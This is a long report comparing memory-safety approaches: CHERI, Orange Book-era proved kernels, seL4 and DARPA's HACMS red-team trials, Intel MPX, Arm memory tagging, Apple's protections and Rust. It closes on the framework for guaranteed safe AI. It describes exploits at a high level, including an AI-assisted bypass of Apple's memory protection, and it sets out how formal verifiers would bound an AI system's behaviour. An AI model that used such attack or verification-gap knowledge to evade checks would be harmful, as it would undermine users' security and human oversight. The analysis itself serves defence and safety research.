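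The software work can be prohibitive even if developers need to change less than 0.1% of the code, partly because of scale. If a phone maker's operating system, libraries and applications came to 100 million lines, 0.1% would be 100,000 lines, scattered among programs that belong to thousands of companies. Each company would have to find the problems in its own code, test the result and maintain a second version for as long as ordinary phones remained in use. The CHERI Alliance, the technology's trade association, acknowledges that operating systems need far more work than applications. It counts over 10,000 open-source packages ported to CheriBSD, an operating system that phones do not run.

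A large company could drive CHERI's adoption. The evaluators named Windows, Android and Apple's two main systems as the operating systems that mattered, and Apple also controls the processors its systems run on. But such a company would have to pay for the transition and ask outside developers to help, and its customers might not reward it. The evaluators cite survey evidence that many consumers worry about cyber security but few will pay extra for it. Existing phones also get some protection from cheaper measures such as memory tagging, which needs far fewer software changes.

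### Microcontrollers as the new route

A more promising market emerged from work the programme had not originally funded on microcontrollers, the small processors inside devices such as sensors and industrial controls. Microsoft's *What's the smallest variety of CHERI?* (2022) describes an attempt to fit CHERI into the cheapest microcontrollers, which have tens to hundreds of kilobytes of memory, compared with Morello's gigabytes. Microsoft called its version CHERIoT and released an open-source processor design for it, based on one from the non-profit company lowRISC.

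Much of what was difficult on phones is easier on microcontrollers. A device maker usually compiles all of a microcontroller's software together and installs it as a single package, so the maker can switch everything to capabilities at once without waiting for outside developers. Microcontrollers also have far less memory to search for capabilities to freed objects, and CHERIoT includes reliable use-after-free protection as standard. The British programme began funding CHERIoT test boards, which its last group of companies used instead of Morello. One board, Sonata, was on general sale for about £340.

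Three companies planned commercial CHERI processors, and in mid-2025 the evaluators expected the first by the end of the year or early in 2026. In March 2026 the CHERIoT project announced on its website that SCI Semiconductor had received its first ICENI chips from the factory. These were the first CHERIoT processors made as finished chips rather than simulated in software or on reprogrammable hardware, and they run at up to 250 MHz. A co-founder of SCI wrote the announcement, but a working chip on a circuit board is easy enough to verify, and SCI was about to show it at a trade fair.

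SCI then raised £5 million in September. Today's Startup News' *SCI Semiconductor Raises £5M* (2026) reports that SCI had £7.7 million in government contracts and more than £2 million in orders, and that Google Research and Microsoft had become partners. SCI's chief executive called demand "overwhelming", and the company hopes to sell to manufacturers that must comply with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. But the government contracts were worth nearly four times as much as the orders, which may not have been delivered yet. In November, Hackett's *SCI Semiconductor* (2026), a notice in the electronics magazine *CIE*, still described the company as developing its ICENI chips. Some customers want SCI's product, but there is little sign so far of sales on the scale of the ordinary microcontroller business.

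Codasip, which licenses processor designs to chip makers, has taken a larger risk. It announced a CHERI processor design in 2023 without British programme money, and has since sold its low-end, non-CHERI product line to concentrate on CHERI designs. In CHERI Alliance's *Why Codasip went all‑in on CHERI*, chief executive Ron Black says that defence will be the first commercial market, followed by critical infrastructure. Customers in these areas asked for physical chips and development boards, so Codasip is expanding into those too. Black reports "true market pull", but the interviewer mentions that Codasip's board was exploring a sale of the company nine months earlier. Codasip may have been looking for a niche as much as responding to demand.

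Among the larger companies, Microsoft, which created CHERIoT, has gone furthest. The CHERI Research Centre, which Cambridge founded in 2025 with government support, reports that Microsoft published a post in May 2026 about its own use of the technology. Google has contributed a CHERIoT simulator and has its research partnership with SCI.

RISC-V International, which maintains the open RISC-V instruction set, is also developing a standard CHERI extension, called "Y", for 32-bit and 64-bit processors. Once it is finished, software written for one company's CHERI chip should run on another's. The European standards body ETSI is defining levels of memory safety that buyers and regulators could write into contracts and rules. In November 2025 UKRI announced another £21 million to help bring CHERI into use.

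### Are the remaining barriers ordinary?

CHERI's supporters can fairly say it is too early to call the technology a commercial failure. New processor architectures spread slowly, and the British programme's planners always expected its main economic effects to come well after 2024. The present obstacles also look like the usual problems of a new platform. In *CHERI Adoption Programme*, Finney (2026) gave interim results in April from a government-funded adoption study. The top five blockers were a shortage of chips (including any that can run Linux), unfinished standards and supply chains, incomplete Linux support, too few examples of use, and fragmented developer tools. Finney works for the CHERI Alliance, so he may favour an optimistic diagnosis, but the list fits the other evidence. The Munich team's trouble with OpenSSL, for example, is the kind of problem that more porting would fix.

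CHERI also slows programs less than the 432, whose object system slowed them by an estimated factor of two to three. CHERI's worst slowdown for a whole database was 53%, on a prototype that probably exaggerates the effect, and several programs barely slowed down.

Ordinary barriers can last a long time if nobody has a strong enough reason to remove them. Digital Security by Design set out in 2019 to solve the shortage of chips and software. Over six years, with more than £300 million of public and private money, it produced a convincing prototype, a trained community and a lot of ported code. The evaluators still concluded that mainstream adoption needed a major supplier to ask for CHERI. More time will help with tools and standards, but it won't necessarily give a phone maker a reason to adopt CHERI first.

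A CHERI chip that ran Linux and sold to customers outside defence would be much better evidence that developers will adopt CHERI widely than success in microcontrollers would be. Microcontroller makers control all the software on their devices, so they can avoid the coordination problem that stopped CHERI on phones. Buyers of a Linux chip would depend on software from many companies that had no contract with the chip's maker.

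## Operating systems built for proof: DEC's VAX security kernel and seL4

CHERI limits the damage faulty software can do. Developers can also try to prove that the most important software is free of certain kinds of faults, which is closer to what guaranteed safe AI would require. American computer companies tried this with operating systems in the 1980s, under a government scheme that graded their products, and found few buyers. In 2009, researchers in Australia completed a much stronger proof for seL4, a small operating-system kernel, and the US military later tested seL4 in aircraft.

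### The Orange Book

The scheme grew out of a problem with shared computers. Lipner (2015), in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, gives the example of the Air Force's Military Airlift Command, which ran a mostly unclassified cargo and passenger service but occasionally had to classify a mission. It wanted people without security clearance to keep using the same computers. In 1970, experts advised the Defense Department that no existing operating system could safely keep secret data from those users.

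In 1983 the department published the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book. Companies could submit a product to a centre at the National Security Agency, which examined it and gave it a grade. Adding up Lipner's yearly figures gives the number of evaluations completed at each grade, including repeat evaluations of new versions:

| Grade | Main requirement | Evaluations, 1984–1998 |
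|---|---|---|
| C1 | Users can restrict access to their own files | 1 |
| C2 | The same, with finer control and records of who did what | 32 |
| B1 | The system enforces security clearances | 28 |
| B2 | A formal model of the security policy | 6 |
| B3 | A convincing argument that the design fits the model | 5 |
| A1 | A proof that the design fits the model | 4 |

In systems rated B1 or higher, users could not switch off the rules on clearances. Suppose an officer with access to secret files runs a game that contains hidden code for copying them. The system blocks the copy, because a program working at the secret level cannot write to an unclassified file.

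For an A1 grade, developers had to express this policy mathematically, write a formal description of the system's design, and use an approved software tool to prove that the design obeyed the policy. They also had to show that the code matched the design, but ordinary argument and testing were enough for this. Drafts of the Orange Book included a higher grade, A2, which required proof down to the source code. By the early 1980s it was clear that nobody could do this for a program as large as an operating-system kernel, and the published version moved the idea to a speculative section called "beyond A1".

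According to Lipner's history, the centre's staff expected a growing market for certified systems, in which companies would start at C2, move up to B1 and then build systems at the higher grades. Lipner mentions no agency that committed to buying a given number of A1 systems. Some agencies asked for strong security when they invited bids but later waived or weakened the requirement.

### DEC's VAX security kernel

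Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), whose VAX minicomputer had easily outperformed Intel's 432, began planning an A1 system in 1981. *Lessons from VAX/SVS for High-Assurance VM Systems* (Lipner, Jaeger and Zurko, 2012) describes it as a virtual machine monitor, a program that makes one computer behave like several separate ones. Each could run one of DEC's ordinary operating systems, while the security kernel underneath controlled what passed between them. Customers could therefore keep much of their existing software.

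DEC had a working prototype by 1984 but did not start full testing outside the company until late 1989. The kernel had almost 50,000 executable statements. Its formal design description would have been more than 12,000 lines long, but DEC never finished it. The outside tests went well and the engineers were confident of an A1 grade, but the proof was still incomplete when DEC cancelled the project in 1990.

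Lipner, the manager responsible, says the market was too small. The long development had also left DEC with a dated product. It ran on hardware that was slow and expensive compared with the newest VAX machines. The kernel was designed for many users sharing one computer, but customers were moving to individual workstations. To save time, DEC had left out support for Ethernet, a common way of connecting computers, and potential customers complained. DEC planned to fix all this but did not expect sales to repay the cost. US export rules for B3 and A1 operating systems would also have made the kernel hard to sell, even to NATO allies.

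Other companies also had trouble finding enough customers, which supports Lipner's explanation, though some of his colleagues disagreed with it and he had an obvious reason to blame the market for a product he cancelled. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 of the original SCOMP, the first system to earn an A1 grade, and never broke even on it. When Honeywell moved SCOMP to newer hardware, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 grade would enlarge the market by at most 5% compared with B3, so the company stopped its formal proof work. IBM built a B2 version of Xenix, a kind of Unix, then stopped marketing it and gave it to a security consultancy.

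IBM's decision suggests that export controls were not the main problem, since the harshest rules applied only to B3 and A1. The missing features mattered more at DEC, but DEC could have added them if it had expected enough sales. Weak demand therefore seems the best explanation for the cancellation, though the export rules and slow development both reduced demand.

### What buyers wanted instead

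Most commercial customers had no use for security clearances. Banks, for example, worried more about someone changing their records than about someone reading them. The clearance rules were awkward even for the armed forces. Lipner cites the Naval Research Laboratory's Military Message Experiment, which found that a system built on the standard clearance model was almost unusable for email between people with different clearances. Developers could make such systems usable by exempting trusted programs from the rules, but the exemptions weakened the proof's guarantees for the whole system.

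Companies also found the grading unpredictable. A draft of the criteria named RACF, IBM's add-on security product, as an example of C2, but RACF received only a C1 in 1984, apparently because it did not guarantee that new files would be free of data left over from deleted ones. IBM's engineers thought that control would slow the system too much. By the mid-1980s evaluators were demanding detailed design documents even for C2 and B1 products, so companies hired people to write documents that their own programmers did not use.

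In 1987 the government finally created demand by requiring agencies that handled national-security information to use C2 systems, under the slogan "C2 by '92". The number of evaluations rose from four in 1991 to 17 in 1994, mostly because companies submitted the standard operating systems they already sold. At B1, too, companies had often adapted products that started with fewer security features, according to the National Academies. Purchasing pressure worked when companies could meet the requirement by improving an existing product, but it did not produce a supply of systems designed for proof.

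It is also unclear how much the C2 rule improved security. Lipner thinks companies might have added the same features anyway. In the late 1990s, when independent researchers began publishing flaws in commercial software, certified products held up no better than others.

### What the proofs cost and caught

The best figures on the cost of an A1 design come from LOCK, which Honeywell began under a government contract in 1987 and later spun off into a separate company. In *Cost Profile of a Highly Assured, Secure Operating System*, Smith (2001) used the project's time records to calculate that formal specification and proof added about 58% to the cost of developing the security-critical software. LOCK ran at about 97% of the speed of the hardware supplier's standard Unix system, but it had an extra processor for security decisions.

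The proof work uncovered an impressive 68% of the security flaws that the team found in LOCK's critical mechanisms, but these were only one kind of flaw in one part of the system. When the company turned LOCK into a guard for military email, only 14% of all the flaws it detected were of a type that formal methods could have found. Military and government sites used the email guard, and LOCK's security design became the basis of a commercial firewall called Sidewinder. Both products did a narrow job at the boundary between networks, which is an easier market for a proved system than general-purpose computing.

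### What seL4's developers proved

A microkernel is an operating-system kernel reduced to the functions that must run with full control of the processor. The seL4 microkernel divides up memory, switches between running programs, passes messages between them and uses capabilities to control what each may use. It enforces these capabilities in software on ordinary processors. File systems, network software and most device drivers run outside the kernel as separate programs.

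The team at the Australian research organisation NICTA wrote a specification of everything the seL4 kernel should do and a machine-checked proof that its C code never does anything the specification doesn't allow. This property, called functional correctness, rules out buffer overflows and use-after-free bugs inside the kernel. The proof covered the code, as A2 would have required, rather than only the design, as in an A1 proof. The team later proved that the kernel enforces its access rules and can keep programs isolated from one another. They also proved that the compiled program behaves as the C code specifies, so users no longer have to trust the compiler.

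*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that seL4 has about 10,000 lines of C and its proof about 480,000. Designing and writing the kernel took two person-years, and proving it correct took another 11. The team spent nine more person-years improving their proof tools, which other projects could reuse. Speed was much less of a problem. In a standard test, sending a message between programs took 227 processor cycles on seL4 and 206 on an unverified kernel of the same family, a difference of about 10%.

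The seL4 proof assumes that the hardware works as its makers describe, and the original version also took some hand-written assembly code and the start-up code on trust. Fisher and colleagues describe how such assumptions failed in CompCert, a C compiler that its developer had proved correct. Researchers who tested several compilers with random programs found 325 bugs in total, some of them in CompCert. The CompCert bugs were in a part that the proof did not yet cover and in the description of the hardware. The same researchers spent about six years of processor time looking for errors in the proved part and found none.

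### HACMS: attacking a proved aircraft

DARPA, which also funded CHERI, tested these methods in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS). Britain's Safeguarded AI programme has since treated HACMS as a precedent. One group of researchers rebuilt the software of a small commercial quadcopter, then that of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough to carry two pilots. Professional attackers, the "Red Team", tried to hack into the aircraft before and after the changes.

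The Red Team first had six weeks with the original vehicles, their documents and their source code. They learned to take control of the quadcopter in flight, make it ignore its real operator and crash the operator's computer. The researchers then replaced much of the quadcopter's software, partly with new code in a language that prevents memory errors. They proved that the new system was memory-safe and would reject any message that was malformed or lacked the right credentials. The Red Team then had another six weeks with full access to the code but could not break in.

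This first result is weaker evidence for formal proof than it looks, because the original quadcopter had no security and an ordinary password check might have stopped the same takeover. The rebuilt version also lacked some features, including about a fifth of the original's satellite-guided navigation.

The second round was a much better test. The researchers put seL4 on the computer that handled communications and flight plans, and used it to create two compartments. One held the verified code, and the other ran Linux with an unverified camera application, because real aircraft contain a lot of software that nobody will rewrite. This time the Red Team had administrator access to the Linux compartment and could run anything inside it. In one test they attacked from there while the quadcopter was flying and destroyed the camera application, but the flight-critical software kept working. In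 six weeks they could not get out of the compartment on either aircraft. The safety pilot on the Little Bird noticed no difference in how the aircraft handled.

DARPA did not give the Red Team a carefully built but unverified system for comparison, so the programme can't show how much of the protection came from the proof. The programme also excluded physical attacks, and the researchers assumed the hardware was correct. Still, seL4 contained attackers who knew the source code and already controlled part of the computer, which is a very strong position to attack from.

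In the last phase, DARPA's researchers studied how to use the technology in military ground robots, ships' control systems, networked weapons and satellites. DARPA hoped that military buyers would then demand proofs, and that suppliers would reuse their new skills in civilian products such as insulin pumps. The Orange Book's backers had had similar hopes for military demand. In 2017 Fisher and colleagues reported that industry was adopting seL4, though most of the other verified systems they listed were still research prototypes.

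### Keeping a proof up to date

A company selling a general-purpose operating system based on seL4 would still have to supply almost everything that users notice, including the file system, network software and drivers for thousands of devices. It could run Linux on top, as HACMS did, but bugs in Linux would still expose whatever files and passwords Linux held. Proving all of that software correct would be impractical at seL4's rate. The 11 person-years of proof covered 10,000 lines, so a million lines would take 1,100 person-years. Some other projects needed less proof per line, but they were simpler or less complete.

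The developers would then have to repair the proof whenever they changed the proved code, because the old proof doesn't apply to the new version. Even changes that only make the code faster need proof. For example, seL4's developers added a shortcut for common messages and had to prove that it gave the same results as the slower route. Fisher and colleagues say that verified systems are often slower because researchers stop adding such shortcuts once performance is good enough.

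How much of a proof needs repair after a code change depends on how the software is built. CompCert translates a program in more than ten separate steps, each with its own proof, so a developer who changes one step can often leave the other proofs alone. The parts of a microkernel depend heavily on one another, so changing one part can invalidate facts used elsewhere in the proof.

Government evaluation under the Orange Book added to the delay. Work on Blacker, a set of devices for securing a military network, began in 1984, and it received its A1 grade in 1991 after five years of evaluation. Peter Neumann of SRI, later one of the leaders of the CHERI project, observed that a company had usually moved on by three or four versions before the evaluators finished with the first, which left buyers to choose between the certified version and the current one.

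Weaker automatic checks can keep pace with a product that changes every day. Facebook's Infer tool examines each proposed change to the company's phone apps in under ten minutes, and programmers must deal with the problems it finds before they can add the change. It proves only that the code is free of two kinds of bug, null-pointer errors and resource leaks. Unless writing proofs comes to require much less work, perhaps with the help of AI, a company that releases software often will find a tool like Infer far easier to adopt than a full proof.

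HACMS avoided some of the upkeep. Because seL4 isolates the compartments whatever runs inside them, engineers could update the camera software every week without changing the kernel's proof. They would need new proof work only when they changed the kernel or the verified flight code, which they could do much less often. This suits an aircraft, where the most dangerous functions are fairly small and stable. It helps much less when the part that could do the most harm also changes every week.

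## Cheaper routes to memory safety: Intel MPX, memory tagging and Rust

Most software companies can neither prove all their code correct nor wait for CHERI processors to become common. Since 2015 they have had less demanding ways to deal with memory-safety bugs. Intel added bounds checking to its ordinary processors, Arm designed a lighter-weight check called memory tagging, and Google began writing new parts of Android in Rust, a programming language that prevents most memory errors. Intel's feature had almost disappeared from Linux by early 2020, but memory tagging and Rust code are now in widely sold phones.

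### Intel MPX

Intel announced its Memory Protection Extensions (MPX) in 2013 and included them in its Skylake processors from late 2015. A programmer turned MPX on by recompiling a C or C++ program with a couple of extra settings. The compiler then added instructions that checked each pointer against its lower and upper bounds before the program used the pointer. In the earlier overflow example, the check would fail at the seventeenth byte, as it does on CHERI.

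MPX left pointers at 64 bits and stored their bounds elsewhere, so protected programs could still exchange pointers with old libraries. The processor's registers held only four sets of bounds, so the rest went into tables in memory, where each lookup took two extra memory reads and several smaller steps.

*Intel MPX Explained* (Oleksenko, Kuvaiskii and colleagues, 2017) tested MPX on 38 benchmark programs and three server applications. MPX slowed the benchmarks by about 50% on average with Intel's own compiler and about 150% with GCC, a widely used free compiler. Memory use roughly doubled. AddressSanitizer, a debugging tool that runs entirely in software, slowed programs by about 55%, so Intel's hardware gained almost nothing in speed. One reason was that the processor had to do many of the checks one after another, which a later chip might have fixed.

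MPX did nothing about use-after-free bugs. It also stored a pointer's bounds separately from the pointer, so one thread could load a pointer and then load bounds that another thread had just changed. The processor might then stop a correct program or miss an overflow. CHERI avoids this problem by keeping the bounds inside the pointer.

MPX's compatibility with old code weakened it further. If an unprotected library changed a pointer, MPX treated that pointer as having no limits. Intel's and GCC's developers had also written checked versions of only the most common C library functions. When Oleksenko and colleagues tried a known overflow in the Nginx web server, AddressSanitizer caught it, but MPX missed it because the overflow happened inside a library function that had no checked version.

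MPX stopped all 64 attacks in a standard test suite with the right settings, but 41 of them succeeded with GCC's default settings. Of the 38 benchmarks, 33 ran correctly with GCC and 30 with Intel's compiler. Some of the failures occurred because MPX rejected common C programming habits.

GCC's developers dropped MPX from version 9.1 in 2019. Dave Hansen, an Intel engineer who worked on Linux, then proposed removing it from the kernel. He wrote in *x86* (Hansen, 2019) that MPX had "failed to gain wide adoption in the industry" and was no longer worth maintaining. Linux was the only mainstream operating system that had ever supported it widely. Larabel (2020) reported in *Gutting Out Intel MPX Support To Be Finished Up* that by January 2020 Linux developers were about to remove what was left.

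MPX required much less of developers than CHERI does, and it avoided the hardware shortage that held CHERI back because Intel had already put it in chips that people were buying anyway. It was easy to try, but it still failed because developers had little reason to accept such a large slowdown for incomplete protection.

### How memory tagging works

Arm's Memory Tagging Extension (MTE) trades certainty for speed and compatibility. The processor attaches a 4-bit tag (a number from 0 to 15) to every 16 bytes of memory. When a program requests memory, the allocator chooses a tag, applies it to that memory and puts a copy in the unused top bits of the pointer. The processor compares the two tags on each access and reports an error if they differ.

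In the overflow example, the 16-byte name buffer might have tag 5 and the memory after it tag 9. Writing the seventeenth byte would then use a pointer tagged 5 to access memory tagged 9, and the processor would detect the mismatch. The allocator can change the tag when it frees or reuses memory, so tagging also catches most use-after-free bugs.

If the allocator chooses tags at random, a bad pointer has a 1 in 16 chance of matching the memory it reaches, so the processor catches about 94% of such accesses. An attack that needs two independent bad accesses gets through once in 256 attempts on average. *Memory Tagging and how it improves C/C++ memory safety* (Serebryany, Stepanov and colleagues, 2018) points out that an allocator can also ensure neighbouring objects always have different tags, so the processor always catches an overflow that runs straight from one object into the next.

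CHERI blocks an access outside a capability's bounds however many times the attacker tries. With tagging, an attacker who gets 16 attempts, each against fresh random tags, has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. But the failed attempts usually crash the program and may send the developer a report of the bug. Noh, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *ARM MTE Performance in Practice (Extended Version)* that this would badly hurt companies that sell spyware, because they reuse each attack many times and need it to go unnoticed.

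Tagging also depends on keeping the tags secret. An attacker who learns an object's tag and can alter a pointer can write that tag into the pointer, whereas altering the bytes of a CHERI capability makes it invalid. Because a whole object has one tag, tagging doesn't detect an overflow from one part of the object into another.

Google wanted tagging partly because it finds bugs that testing misses. Its researchers wrote the 2018 paper to persuade makers of processors and operating systems to support tagging. They reported that a version of Chrome with added memory checks, run by a small share of Windows users, was finding two or three bugs a week despite Google's heavy testing. Tagging could find such bugs in ordinary copies of a program with much less overhead. Developers would benefit from these bug reports even if nobody attacked their users.

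The cost of tagging depends heavily on the chip. In synchronous mode, the processor stops a bad access before it takes effect. In asynchronous mode, it lets the access happen and records the error for the operating system to find later, which is usually faster but gives an attacker a brief opening. Noh and colleagues measured both on SPEC, a standard collection of benchmark programs:

| Processor and mode | Benchmarks | Average added time | Worst case |
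|---|---|---|---|
| Google Pixel 8, fastest core, synchronous | SPEC 2006 | 56% | 564% |
| Google Pixel 8, fastest core, asynchronous | SPEC 2006 | 8% | 21% |
| AmpereOne server chip, synchronous | SPEC 2006 | 10% | 43% |
| AmpereOne server chip, synchronous | SPEC 2017 | 3% | 14% |
| Apple M5, synchronous | SPEC 2017 | 2% | 12% |

The 564% figure comes from one type of core, whose design makes writes to memory wait for one another while their tags are checked. Ampere told the researchers that it had fixed, in its next chip, the cause of its own worst results. Some of the researchers work for Ampere and Google, but the low averages on two unrelated designs are good evidence that synchronous tagging doesn't have to be slow.

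### Apple's Memory Integrity Enforcement

Apple turned memory tagging on by default in September 2025 with the iPhone 17 and iPhone Air. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* describes a system that protects the kernel and more than 70 processes. Developers can also turn it on for their own apps, and Apple especially wanted messaging and social-media apps to use it, because attackers can target a particular person through them.

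Apple found Arm's original design too weak to use against attackers and worked with Arm on an enhanced version, which Arm released in 2022. The original did not check accesses to untagged memory, such as a program's global variables, so an attacker could overflow from tagged memory into those variables without matching a tag. The enhanced version prevents this. Apple also designed its chips so that attackers cannot work out tags from small differences in timing, a method researchers had used to defeat tagging on Google's Pixel phones.

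Apple uses only the synchronous mode, so it had to reduce the number of tag checks. Its memory allocators already kept different types of data in separate regions, which makes it hard for a bug involving one type to corrupt another. These regions are made of 16-kilobyte pages, which are too large to separate small objects of the same type, so Apple uses tags mainly for those objects. Its engineers could then estimate how many checks the operating system would need and design the chip to handle that many. They devoted chip area, processor speed and memory for storing tags to the feature.

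The project took five years. Few other companies could have done it this way, because Apple designs the processor, writes the operating system, supplies the programming tools and sells the phone. Apple also introduced the software in stages. According to The Eclectic Light Company's *Will Macs get Apple's new memory protection?* (2025), it began moving its kernel to the new kind of allocator in iOS 15 and had converted an estimated 95% of the kernel's code by iOS 16. That software protected older iPhones too, years before the new chips arrived. Buyers did not have to learn about tags or wait for anyone else's software, much as the System/38's customers did not have to learn about capabilities.

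### How the protection has held up

Apple had its own attack team try to break the system from 2020 to 2025. The team tried to adapt real exploit chains from earlier spyware, replacing any bug that no longer worked, but could not rebuild any of the chains. The team was testing its employer's product, but some outside evidence also suggests that the new devices are harder to attack. ElcomSoft, which sells software for extracting data from phones, acknowledges in *New Security Features and Low-Level Extraction of iOS 26* that its extraction tool fails on Apple's newest chips. It attributes this to the chips' hardware security in general, of which tagging is only one part.

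Skilled attackers have since got past the protection several times. In May 2026 Calif, a small security company, announced an exploit that let an attacker with an ordinary user account take full control of a Mac with an M5 chip while the kernel's protection was on. Calif's researchers found the bugs on April 25 with help from Anthropic's AI model Mythos Preview, and had a working exploit by May 1. They said human expertise was still important for getting past the new protection.

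In October Calif demonstrated a jailbreak of the iPhone 18 Pro, removing Apple's restrictions on the phone. Apple responded with a software update, according to iTnews' *Apple rains on MIE-bypassing iPhone jailbreak parade with iOS update*. In November Calif showed an attack on a phone in Lockdown Mode, Apple's setting for people at high risk of spyware. Rechsteiner (2026) reports in *Blockierungsmodus geknackt* that the victim had to accept a malicious PDF over AirDrop, Apple's file-sharing feature. The attack survived an update to iOS 27.2, but it was unclear whether it would work on a phone already running that version.

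These attacks show that tagging, even in Apple's expensive version, does not make memory bugs harmless, but not that it failed at its stated purpose of making attacks much more expensive. Calif is a highly skilled team, and its phone attack needed the victim's cooperation. However, an exploit that takes a week to build is worrying for a defence meant to make attacks expensive, particularly if AI keeps making bugs easier to find. Calif held back the technical details so that Apple could fix the bugs, so it is hard to judge whether CHERI would have stopped the attacks.

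### Rust in Android

Rust is a programming language whose compiler tracks which part of a program owns each piece of memory and rejects code that could use the memory after freeing it. Rust also checks array accesses while the program runs, so the 24-byte copy in the overflow example would stop with an error. Programmers can mark a block of code as "unsafe" to do things the compiler can't check, such as controlling hardware. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in such blocks.

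Rewriting all of Android in Rust would have been a huge job, so Google concentrated on new code. This works because old code tends to have fewer memory-safety bugs left, since testers, users and attackers keep finding them and engineers keep fixing them. If engineers remove half of the remaining bugs every two years, only an eighth of the original bugs are left after six years, even if nobody rewrites anything. New C++ code would keep adding bugs, but new Rust code adds very few.

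Google's yearly figures fit this explanation. Memory-safety bugs made up more than 70% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019. Their share then fell steadily, dropping below 20% for the first time in 2025. Rust was only one cause, since Google also wrote code in Java and Kotlin, which are memory-safe too. Its engineers were still adding C++, and the amount of new Rust code only slightly overtook that of new C++ code in 2025. The share is a rough measure of progress because it can also fall if other kinds of bugs become more common.

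Vander Stoep compares the languages more directly. Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with roughly 1,000 per million lines in its older C and C++ code. The comparison favours Rust somewhat, because people have had much longer to find bugs in the older code. But even if they eventually found 50 such bugs in that Rust code, the Rust rate would still be a hundredth of the C and C++ rate.

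The one Rust bug was a buffer overflow in an unsafe part of an image decoder. Google fixed it before release, and Vander Stoep reports that Android's memory allocator would have made it impossible to exploit anyway. Google still needs its mitigations, although Rust greatly reduces the number of bugs they have to catch.

Rust also made Google's developers more productive, which probably helped it spread. Compared with C++ changes of similar size, Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions and spent about 25% less time in review. Google undid medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. Google didn't assign work to the two languages at random, and some C++ changes may have been harder because they involved old, tangled code. Still, many of the same engineers wrote both, and the differences lasted for several years. If Google's figures are even roughly right, programmers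 who have learned Rust may need less work to write memory-safe code than to write C++.

Rust changes a program as deeply as many redesigns do, but a company can adopt it one file at a time. A new Rust component can work alongside old C++ code and is safer from the day it ships. CHERI offers less of this flexibility, as the Munich team found when one missing library stopped its MySQL port. Google could also choose where to start with Rust, and Chromium's engineers replaced the code that reads PNG images, JSON data and web fonts, which regularly handles files from untrusted sources.

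### Did the rivals reduce demand for CHERI?

Tagging and Rust give phone makers less reason to buy CHERI. Microsoft's more optimistic estimate was that CHERI, with other mitigations, would stop about two thirds of memory-safety vulnerabilities. That would be about 47% of all vulnerabilities in a product where 70% are memory-safety vulnerabilities, but about 13% where only 20% are, and the benefit would keep shrinking as developers wrote more Rust. Apple has also devoted chip area and years of engineering to tagging, and would have to devote more to replace it with CHERI or add CHERI alongside it.

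But some of that work could make CHERI easier to adopt later. Tagging and CHERI both attach hidden bits to every 16 bytes of memory, and those bits have to travel with the data through the processor's caches. A chip maker that has built this for tagging has probably built part of the hardware CHERI needs. Tagging also reveals out-of-bounds accesses that would crash a program on CHERI, so developers who fix them now will have less to repair if they port the program to CHERI later.

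CHERI would also offer protections that the alternatives can't. It could protect old C and C++ code that nobody plans to rewrite, including code that Rust programs call. Its compartments could also limit the damage from bugs unrelated to memory. Noh and colleagues are enthusiastic about tagging but write that it is "not a substitute for sound mitigations", meaning ones that catch every violation.

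On phones, CHERI's rivals have probably reduced demand for it more than they have prepared the way for it. Their technical groundwork helps only if a phone maker decides to adopt CHERI, and each improvement in tagging or Rust makes that less urgent. More attacks like Calif's could make it more urgent, especially if they became cheap enough to use against ordinary customers. But Apple could respond to October's jailbreak with a software update, which costs far less than a new processor architecture.

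## Guaranteed safe AI and Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

A CHERI processor can check every memory access because it only has to test whether the address is inside the capability's bounds. Guaranteed safe AI would put a similar check on what an AI system does to the outside world. To build that check, someone must first describe mathematically how the world responds to the system and which results are unacceptable.

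*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) combined several proposals of this kind into one framework. Its co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, who also proposed Scientist AI. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research with public money, has committed £59 million to a programme that Dalrymple designed around the same idea. The programme has since changed course, for reasons relevant to whether developers would adopt such a system.

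### A bound that depends on a model

The framework has three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings, including the designers' uncertainty. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier uses the world model to check whether the system meets the specification, and produces evidence that outsiders can inspect.

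If W is the world model, S the specification and ε the chosen limit, the guarantee for a period of time T is:

P_W (the system violates S during T) ≤ ε

This means that if the world behaves as W describes, the probability that the system violates S is at most ε. A proof that the system never violates S is the special case where ε is zero. Dalrymple and colleagues want society to choose ε, ideally through public deliberation, much as regulators set acceptable risks for aircraft and nuclear plants.

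The bound doesn't include the chance that W is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for it. If the chance that the world departs from the model is at most δ at each step, a system that provably meets its specification over n steps will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − δ)ⁿ. A controller that acts every five minutes takes 105,120 steps a year. With δ at one in a million, the guarantee is only about 90% for the year but better than 99.99% for a four-hour shift. This is a good argument for their suggestion to approve a system for a limited period and shut it down unless it passes verification again.

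They also grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The three scales have different lengths, so a 5 in one column is not equivalent to a 5 in another:

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Human judges' intuitions | Improvised tests |
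| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, which people test against known science | Ordinary language that an opaque AI interprets | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts fully audit | Hand-written formal rules for a few limited properties | Tests with randomly varied content |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they follow from physical laws | Logical rules that rely on neural networks to recognise some concepts | Automated attacks that adapt to the system's responses |
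| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Rules that AI writes in parts and humans audit | The same attacks, guided by the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties | A search that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | | Everything humans might want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known measure of what remains unsearched |
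| 9 | | | A sound upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

Dalrymple and colleagues think a strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. AI developers mostly rely on tests and on people who try to make the system misbehave, and these methods fall in the lower half of the scale. A single system can mix levels. For instance, it can have a rigorous model of its sensors and a much looser one of the people around it.

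### A battery with a verified backup

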